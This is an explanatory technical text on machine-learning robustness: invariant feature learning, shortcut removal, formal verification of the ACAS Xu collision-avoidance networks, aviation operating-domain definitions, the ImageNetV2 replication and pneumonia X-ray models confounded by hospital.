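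P(X_v) P(Y | X_v) P(X_s | Y, X_v) = P(X_s) P(Y | X_s) P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The left side describes a world where X_v comes first and helps determine Y, and the right side describes one where X_s does. These resemble the two worlds used to show that λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but here the algorithm has the right answer to every training example and lacks only the environment labels.

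They then built the second process as a counterpart to the coloured digits. In this version, colour is stable and shape matches the answer in only 10% of test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Knows the environments? | Training, shape stable | Training, colour stable | Test, shape stable | Test, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.4 | 86.3 | 14.5 | 80.1 |
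| Invariant learning | Yes | 71.4 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL (guesses the environments) | No | 72.5 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF (learns from a first model's mistakes) | No | 76.7 | 76.6 | 21.2 | 74.2 |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model and uses it to divide the data into environments. This works on the coloured digits because the first model relies mainly on colour, which happens to be the spurious feature. On the twin, colour is again the stronger feature but is also the stable one, and EIIL discards it. The training columns would not reveal this mistake, because each method without environment labels has nearly the same training accuracy on both tasks, as one would expect from data with the same pooled distribution. EIIL's 67.2% therefore depends on the assumption, correct for the coloured digits, that the stronger feature is the spurious one.

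Such guesses can be reasonable. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility for graphs, such as the molecular diagrams used in drug discovery. They propose avoiding it by assuming that stable and spurious features never have equally strong links to the answer. This rules out some ambiguous cases, and they write that it also resolves the ZIN example. But colour has the stronger link in all four environments of that example, so both processes satisfy the assumption, and someone still has to know whether the stronger feature is the stable one. For this, their method relies on an assistant model, which must be sensitive to the shift.

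### What a recorded variable has to do

Environment labels are often missing, but data frequently come with a timestamp, a location or other notes. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such a variable, Z, to reconstruct the environments. It learns a function ρ(Z) that sorts the examples into a few groups. It picks the grouping in which the model's features look least stable, and trains the model to keep only the features that still look stable under that grouping.

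Whether this works depends on two conditions. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once X is known, measured as entropy (this H is unrelated to the model class in the bounds).

1. For every grouping ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once the stable features are known, the recorded variable gives no further information about the answer.
2. For every spurious feature X_s, there is some grouping ρ for which H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is greater than zero. Some way of dividing the data by the recorded variable has to change what that feature indicates about the answer.

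Suppose each image had a timestamp, and the first half of the coloured digits came from the first training environment and the second half from the other. The timestamp meets the first condition because shape matches the answer 75% of the time in both halves. It meets the second because splitting by time reduces the uncertainty about the answer given colour, from about 0.610 bits in the pooled data to 0.595 bits. The difference is only 0.014 bits, but it can be detected with enough data.

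If the two conditions hold, ZIN finds exactly the stable features, given some technical assumptions, chiefly that the model class is rich enough and that every feature carries some information of its own. Both conditions are necessary, because without the first ZIN gets the stable features wrong, and without the second it keeps a spurious one. Z therefore cannot be a direct cause or effect of the answer. Engineers also cannot construct Z from the inputs and answers they already have, because grouping examples by their answers makes even stable features look unstable.

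In one simulation, Lin and colleagues gave each example a position on a map and varied the spurious relation from south to north but not from west to east. Accuracy in the worst test environment depended heavily on the choice of Z.

| What ZIN used as Z | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| North–south only | 77.2% |
| West–east only | 16.8% |
| The inputs themselves | 26.0% |
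| The inputs and answers | 58.9% |

Ordinary training scored 16.6%, so the west–east coordinate helped very little. The gains on real data were smaller. For classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the unseen region, ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate records 62.5% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. The paper's explanation for the lower score with climate records is that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. In another task, recognising smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% to 67.3% as ZIN was given seven recorded facial attributes instead of one, none of which was gender.

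Time and place are ordinary ODD entries, and they can expose a spurious feature that nobody thought to list, provided that the feature's relation to the answer varies with them. That variation has to be in the training data. A developer who collects data only in one city in dry daylight, to match a narrow ODD, has held constant the conditions that could have revealed the problem.

The developer must also have reason to believe that the two conditions hold, but the first refers to the stable features, which the method is supposed to find. Chen and colleagues point out that these requirements can't be verified without further assumptions. The data alone can't support them, but a causal argument can, for example that the hour of the day has no direct effect on whether an animal is a cow.

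### Different environments are worth more than many environments

Collecting data in more places helps only if it adds variation in how often the spurious feature matches the answer. With the timestamped digits, ten training environments would still yield a difference of 0.014 bits if colour matched the answer 80% of the time in five of them and 90% in the other five. Two environments at 70% and 99.9% have about the same average match rate, but the difference rises to 0.165 bits, more than eleven times as much.

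Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for a simplified model. An input has d dimensions, of which k are stable and d − k spurious. (This d is unrelated to the divergence.) In environment e, the spurious part of the input is

X_s = μ_e Y + noise,

where the vector μ_e says how strongly each spurious dimension follows the answer there. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable part. If the differences between these vectors cover all d − k spurious dimensions, the stable part is identifiable, apart from exceptional cases in which effects cancel exactly. Since m environments give at most m − 1 independent differences, this condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments.

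With d = 20 and k = 4, that means 17 environments. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues' own simulations used four environments with these dimensions. When they raised their measure of diversity, γ, from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features that their method found rose from 20% to 100%. Their theory also says how diversity trades off against numbers. Under further regularity assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

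k(d − k) / (m γ²).

Doubling the number of environments halves this requirement, while doubling their diversity divides it by four.

Their evidence from images is harder to interpret. On coloured digits, greater diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for invariant learning, but also from 54% to 76% for ordinary training. For two sets of photographs, the "high diversity" setting removed a spurious bias that the environments had shared. This makes the task easier for any method, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone.

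Even with enough data and diversity, finding the stable features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with one spurious feature and a single stable direction hidden among many dimensions. Searching all candidate directions would find the stable one from a reasonable number of examples, but would take exponential time. They show that any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a certain sparse-recovery problem, which is to identify a predictive combination of a few features among many.

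The hardness result assumes, without proof, that a sparse-recovery problem with the required properties exists and has no fast solution. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, a well-known hard problem about finding hidden groups in random networks, but do not claim that it follows from planted clique. The result also concerns the worst case. In the construction, the spurious feature is easy to spot because its correlation with the answer differs between environments, but the stable direction is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues place coloured digits among the easier tasks, where simple comparisons of correlations should work. In their simulations with 20 features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Exhaustive search has to check 4,845 sets to choose 4 features out of 20, and more than 10^42 to choose 40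 out of 200.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Engineers who identify a spurious feature that their model uses, often called a shortcut, can try to train the model to ignore it. Early work on this mostly used datasets with one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens with two. Their UrbanCars images show a city car or a country car against a background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

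Ordinary training reached about 98% accuracy on images like those in training. Accuracy fell by 15 points when only the background was unusual, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were. Li and colleagues then applied four remedies that use shortcut labels. All four reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts when both were labelled. When only the background was labelled, the drop caused by an unusual object grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. When only the object was labelled, the drop caused by an unusual background grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2.

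They also found an unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark for image recognition. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and models had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average across the models tested. Their remedy, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut, reduced all three drops on UrbanCars to under 6 points, but engineers must know the kinds of shortcut in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticises the usual tests for confirming that a model avoids particular known shortcuts without establishing that it uses relevant features instead.

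Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation of the effect using a simplified linear model. Each feature has a strength, and the model is right when the features pointing to the correct answer outweigh those pointing away from it. With invented strengths of 2 for the shape of the car, 3 for the background and 1.5 for the object, a misleading background alone gives a total of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. If engineers remove the object shortcut, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model is wrong, because the object no longer compensates for the background. When both cues are misleading, however, removing the object shortcut improves the total from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, although it can lower accuracy on others. Engineers also don't have to remove every shortcut. In this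 example, removing only the background leaves the shape's 2 against at most 1.5 from the object, so the model gets every group right.

Results on bird photographs with two shortcuts, background and watermark, fit this account. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Alavi's experiments remove shortcuts by editing the images, which works well when the edits are exact. Training with edits proposed and made by AI models beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but did worse than training with exact edits wherever those were available.

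The UrbanCars figures show the same pattern, since every remedy with labels for one shortcut improved accuracy on images where both cues were unusual. Whether such a remedy helps overall depends on where people use the model. Resampling the training data using object labels raised accuracy on those images from 28.8% to 30.7%, but lowered it from 82.2% to 32.9% on images where only the background was unusual. An operator moving the system to a place with different backgrounds and familiar objects would have had much better accuracy without the resampling.

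## Aircraft collision avoidance: a system whose inputs are its operating conditions

A network can exploit a spurious feature only if that feature is in its input. An image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody lists all the watermarks and backgrounds they might depict. Some aircraft systems, however, receive only a few measured quantities, and engineers can write the operating conditions in exactly those quantities. A list of conditions is most likely to capture the shifts that break learned behaviour in systems like these.

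The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn to avoid another, the intruder. Its designers computed this advice with a planning method that weighs the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored it in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained neural networks to replace it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

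The system has seven inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) derived the ranges for distance, angles and speeds from the ranges used in training.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | all directions |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | all headings |
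| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | five values |

Each combination of the last two inputs has its own network, so there are 9 × 5 = 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units each, and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

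The operating conditions of each network therefore form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of its five inputs.

### Proving a property for every input in a box

Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a box contains far more inputs than anyone can simulate. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for all of them at once. It can do so because each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the set of units with positive sums is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can solve linear inequalities.

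A toy network has one input x and two hidden units, which output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that this output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. Each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property.
2. Split the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the network outputs x, which is at most 1.
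3. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the network outputs −x, which is also at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every input in the range. A network with 300 hidden units could require 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It treats each unit's incoming sum and its output as two separate variables, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent while it looks for values that satisfy the other constraints. It then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the possible ranges of other units. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the tighter ranges often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

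One of the real properties, numbered 3, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its box has these limits:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees), which is almost head-on
- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

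The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. To prove it, Reluplex searches the box for an input where "clear of conflict" scores at or below all four other advisories. It found no such input in any of the 42 networks the property covers. The search took just under eight hours and 52,080 splits.

### From days to two minutes

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

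| Property | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
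| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory throughout a particular region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The checks on property 1 alone took more than four days of computing. Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on an extended set of 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Those queries include property 7, whose box covers its network's entire declared range. The next annual contest, held in Lisbon in 2026, again compared tools for scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International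 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Verifiers now handle much larger networks too, but usually over much smaller regions. In one benchmark from the 2025 contest, tools had to determine whether changing every pixel of a test image by up to 1/255 of its range could change the answer of one of two small image classifiers. The best tool settled 125 of the 200 queries. Proofs for all 200 would have covered only small regions around 200 images, whereas property 7 covers every input its network is supposed to receive.

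### Why the list is enough for these proofs

In the notation of the first section, let z be the seven inputs and let failure mean breaking one of the ten properties. The network computes its advisory from z alone, and each property depends only on z and the network's scores, so ℓ(z,u) does not depend on u. Changes in the weather or the intruder's paintwork do not affect whether the network fails at a given z.

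A proof also removes the need to know how often each z occurs. If the failure rate is 0 throughout the box, it stays 0 for any mix of encounters inside it, a guarantee the cat-and-dog testers did not have.

The lookup table solves the other problem, missing answers. In the interleaved-points example, nobody knew the right answer on the even points. Here engineers can look up the desired advisory anywhere in the declared range, including at points that were not in the network's training data.

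The ten properties do not, however, amount to full agreement with the table, and most cover only small regions. Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report this behaviour as acceptable, so the mistake was in the property, but a verifier's output does not distinguish a faulty property from a faulty network.

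### Collisions inside the declared range

A network can satisfy all the properties and still fail to prevent collisions, which is the purpose of ACAS Xu. In the box for property 3, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. A strong turn in that time moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. Bak and Tran define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. So if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, the advisory to turn comes too late everywhere in the box.

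Bak and Tran tested the whole process, in which the networks issue an advisory, the ownship turns, and the networks issue another advisory one second later. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. To make the problem finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

They then worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then repeated the step from those positions. If a chain reached back to where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, they had started outside the system's range and collided while following its advice. This search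 found collisions in less than a minute, and replaying them without rounding showed that they also occurred with the original networks.

In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow ownship. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship could not get clear in time. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

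Every input in these encounters was within the stated conditions, and no shift had occurred since training. Bak and Tran ran the networks rather than the lookup table, so the fault might be in the table's advice or in the networks' approximation of it.

Random testing was much less effective than the backward search at finding the extremes. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, which produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

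A narrower ODD helped. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs avoids all collisions under their assumptions. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise, so few unmanned aircraft could use the system under that restriction. The minimum speed also can't be lowered much, because a collision occurs with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

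### Sensors, pilots and rounding

Once failure means a collision, ℓ depends on u again, and u includes everything that Bak and Tran assumed away.

Sensor error is one example, because the networks receive measured distances and speeds, and an advisory that suits the measurements may not suit the aircraft's true positions. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to see how large an error could change the advisory. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the network's scaled inputs changed it. At the other two, the threshold was between 0.025 and 0.05. Engineers can allow for a known margin of error by proving properties over a wider range of inputs, but the margin then becomes another operating condition. Interference could make a sensor less accurate while every reading stayed in range.

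Pilots may also turn late or not at all, and intruders may manoeuvre. At a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, a five-second delay uses up 9,700 feet of separation. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that can allow for pilot delay, inexact turns and sensor error. It was used to prove safety for a simpler system with smaller networks, but only with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours.

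All of these variables are easy to name in advance, and Bak and Tran list them. A developer could easily add a maximum pilot delay to the ODD. The hard part is proving safety for the wider set of conditions and then keeping pilots within them.

Computers round numbers, so a network on an aircraft may behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the accumulated error increase confidence in the result but don't guarantee that it is correct. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Verifiers can also have bugs. On a benchmark of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, one tool reported proofs of 12 properties and another reported proofs of 18.

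### How aviation engineers divide an ODD

These problems involve different parts of the aircraft, so one list of conditions for the whole system is too crude. The method of Kaakai and colleagues, whose take-off example appeared earlier, starts with the conditions in which the aircraft must work and allocates a domain to each layer below it. Engineers describe each domain with three groups of parameters:

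- environmental parameters, such as air temperature, wind, and brightness for optical sensors
- operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch
- system health parameters, such as whether the system must keep working after a sensor fails.

For each parameter they give a range and, where relevant, how often its values occur.

In the take-off example, the learned component must handle altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. A component here means a trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they give the model a smaller domain that starts at 0 feet. A take-off at −500 feet is then inside the component's domain but outside the model's, so the component has to use some alternative function instead of the model.

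Kaakai and colleagues also sort data by its relation to a domain. Besides the "novelty" data described earlier, they distinguish:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the component |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | parameters at their limits in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet, for the model |
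| Infeasible corner case | parameters at their limits in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | inside the domain only because of a data error | the same point, with the altitude recorded as 2,000 feet |

The categories help because they call for different precautions. A range check catches outliers but not inliers. Detecting inliers requires comparing the input with an independent sensor. Testing can also show that a domain is too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the example's limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the engineers must either exclude them or extend the range.

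According to Kaakai and colleagues, engineers are already applying the method to airborne collision avoidance. ACAS Xu suits it well. Beyond 60,760 feet, for instance, the system reports "clear of conflict", so those distances are inside the system's domain but outside the networks'. However, sorting inputs into categories would not have revealed the collisions Bak and Tran found, because it does not test whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. In the case where the system turned the ownship back, the readings could all have been correct and well within their ranges.

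### When the input is a camera image

Much of this changes when the component receives images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines images from a forward-facing camera, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the system must detect the sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds a pilot takes to react and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection.

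An ODD can specify the taxiing speed, the distance and the light. But the network's input is an array of pixels, whose values also depend on dirt on the sign, whatever stands behind it and reflections from wet ground. No table gives the right answer for every possible array. A runway detector would have the same problem.

Pai therefore uses a probability of failure instead of a proof:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong.

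For this system, the safety analysis allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight. Whether it meets that target depends on how often each kind of image occurs, so Pai calls a careful description of those frequencies a key requirement for the ODD. This brings back the dependence on Q that the ACAS Xu proofs had removed.

Researchers can partly restore the earlier situation by placing an image generator in front of the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind for a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Six tools settled all 60 queries. The results apply only to images the generator can produce, so they don't cover a kind of glare or worn paint that it never produces.

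European guidance did not yet fully address these differences in 2025. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, had worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a 2023 report about using formal methods, such as the proofs above, to assure learned systems. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE were jointly writing a standard (SAE's ARP6983 and EUROCAE's ED-324) for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues call their method one of the standard's cornerstones. Pai reported in 2025 that the industry's guidelines were unfinished and that existing guidance did not explain how to turn a safety target into performance requirements for a learned component. For conventional software, aviation rules require a rigorous development process and do not use failure probabilities, but Pai expects learned components to need both the process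 and the probabilities.

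## Image classifiers that failed although the stated conditions were met

Unlike ACAS Xu, an image classifier has no short list of numerical inputs. Its developers describe the intended images in words, such as "frontal chest X-rays of adults", and test it on a sample of them. The classifier can still make many more errors on later images that fit the same description. In the most careful check of this, researchers used everyday photographs and tried to hold every condition constant.

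### ImageNet collected a second time

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidate images from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to confirm which ones showed the right object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the same procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2. They took images with similar upload dates from Flickr and reused the original instructions for workers, who saw 48 images at a time and selected those that showed the named object.

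Recht and colleagues also tried to keep the difficulty the same. They showed each candidate image to at least ten workers, mixed in some of the original test images, and measured each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who select it as an example of its class. They then chose ten new images per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. The corresponding ODD would be Flickr photographs of these 1,000 kinds of object, from about these years, that people recognise as readily as the originals.

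Every model was less accurate on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, which suggests that the drop didn't come from developers tuning their models to the old test images over the years. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most.

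Recht and colleagues drew two further test sets from the same candidates, using only images that workers had selected more often.

| How they chose the ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

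Selection frequency clearly matters a lot. But the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched set should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in the human annotation but did not establish the exact cause.

### A matched variable that did not match

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the way selection frequency had been measured. With about ten workers per image, luck makes some images look easier than they are. In the paper's analogy, the coins in pile A always land heads and those in pile B are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the coins from pile B that land heads every time, those coins match pile A on the recorded flips, but about half of them will land tails on the next one.

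The Flickr candidates resemble pile B. They include many poor images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most such images from the original set. So when a candidate and an original image have the same measured frequency, the candidate's true frequency is probably lower. In a simplified model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the originals' distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest has the raw candidates' distribution. Here n is the number of workers, and α and β describe the candidates. If α and β are both 2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, 29% of the set is distributed like the raw candidates with ten workers, and 9% with 40 workers.

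Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers screened workers for reliability this time. After they reweighted the new images to match the originals' true frequencies, the accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, give or take 1.5. The estimate depends on a statistical model of frequencies that nobody can observe directly, and a different correction left a gap of 4.6 points. In the first study's raw data, matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the gap from 12 points to 14, which also supports the explanation.

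This is a strong reply to the claim that classifiers fail on images just like those they were tested on. The new images were harder by a measure that everyone involved already considered important. Recht and colleagues had listed the right variable and controlled for it, but they missed a bias in its measurement, which others found only when they analysed the finished dataset.

The same bias can affect an ODD. Suppose a car may drive only in rain below 2.5 mm per hour, and its rain sensor is right on average but noisy. When the sensor reads 2.4, the true rate is more likely to be above the limit in a city where heavy rain is common than in a dry one. An operator could therefore match the readings in the two cities exactly and still have more rain in the wetter city.

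Selection frequency would also be impractical as an operating condition, because 40 people would have to be asked about each photograph before it was classified. It measures how difficult an image is but doesn't identify the cause, and Recht and colleagues could only suggest candidates such as object size, photographic filters and unusual poses. It does show that images that are hard for people can also be hard for models, which one might doubt after reading Ryan and McDermid's warning about human-centred conditions. But in a parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, the new images that were hardest for models were not significantly harder for people.

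Some of the remaining gap may come from differences that nobody matched. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) points out that all the original images date from before 2012, while some of the new ones date from 2012 to 2014. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, consider photographs that show several objects. ImageNet accepts only one answer per image, so a model that names another object in the picture gets no credit. By their count, about 48% of the new images have more than one valid answer, against 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid answer, the drop across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point.

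That result is less decisive than it looks, because the extra answers for the two sets came from separate annotation projects, and a longer list of acceptable answers raises any model's score. In an earlier count of 1,000 images from each set, other researchers found several valid answers for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the originals, a much smaller difference. The number of objects in a picture is easy to list as a condition, but its importance here remains uncertain.

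### Pneumonia models that could identify the hospital

Hospitals differ from one another far more than two batches of Flickr photographs do. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

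| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored much lower on each source separately. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. At those rates, roughly nine in ten positive images in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten negative images came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

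Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Radiographers place a small metal marker beside the patient to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals. But removing the markers would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

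The mixed test had overstated the model's skill, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean that the model became worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. Its score there was about the same as its score within Mount Sinai, and higher than that of either single-source model. Zech and colleagues also found no significant loss in Indiana for the single-source models, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

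Stronger evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied the pneumonia rates. They trained five models, each on 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the total number of pneumonia cases the same for every model.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, mixed test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
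| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately the hospital predicted the correct label, the better the models scored on the mixed test and the worse they scored on the Indiana data. When the hospitals had equal rates, the two scores were nearly the same. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, about ±0.09, but unequal rates lowered them in all four cases.

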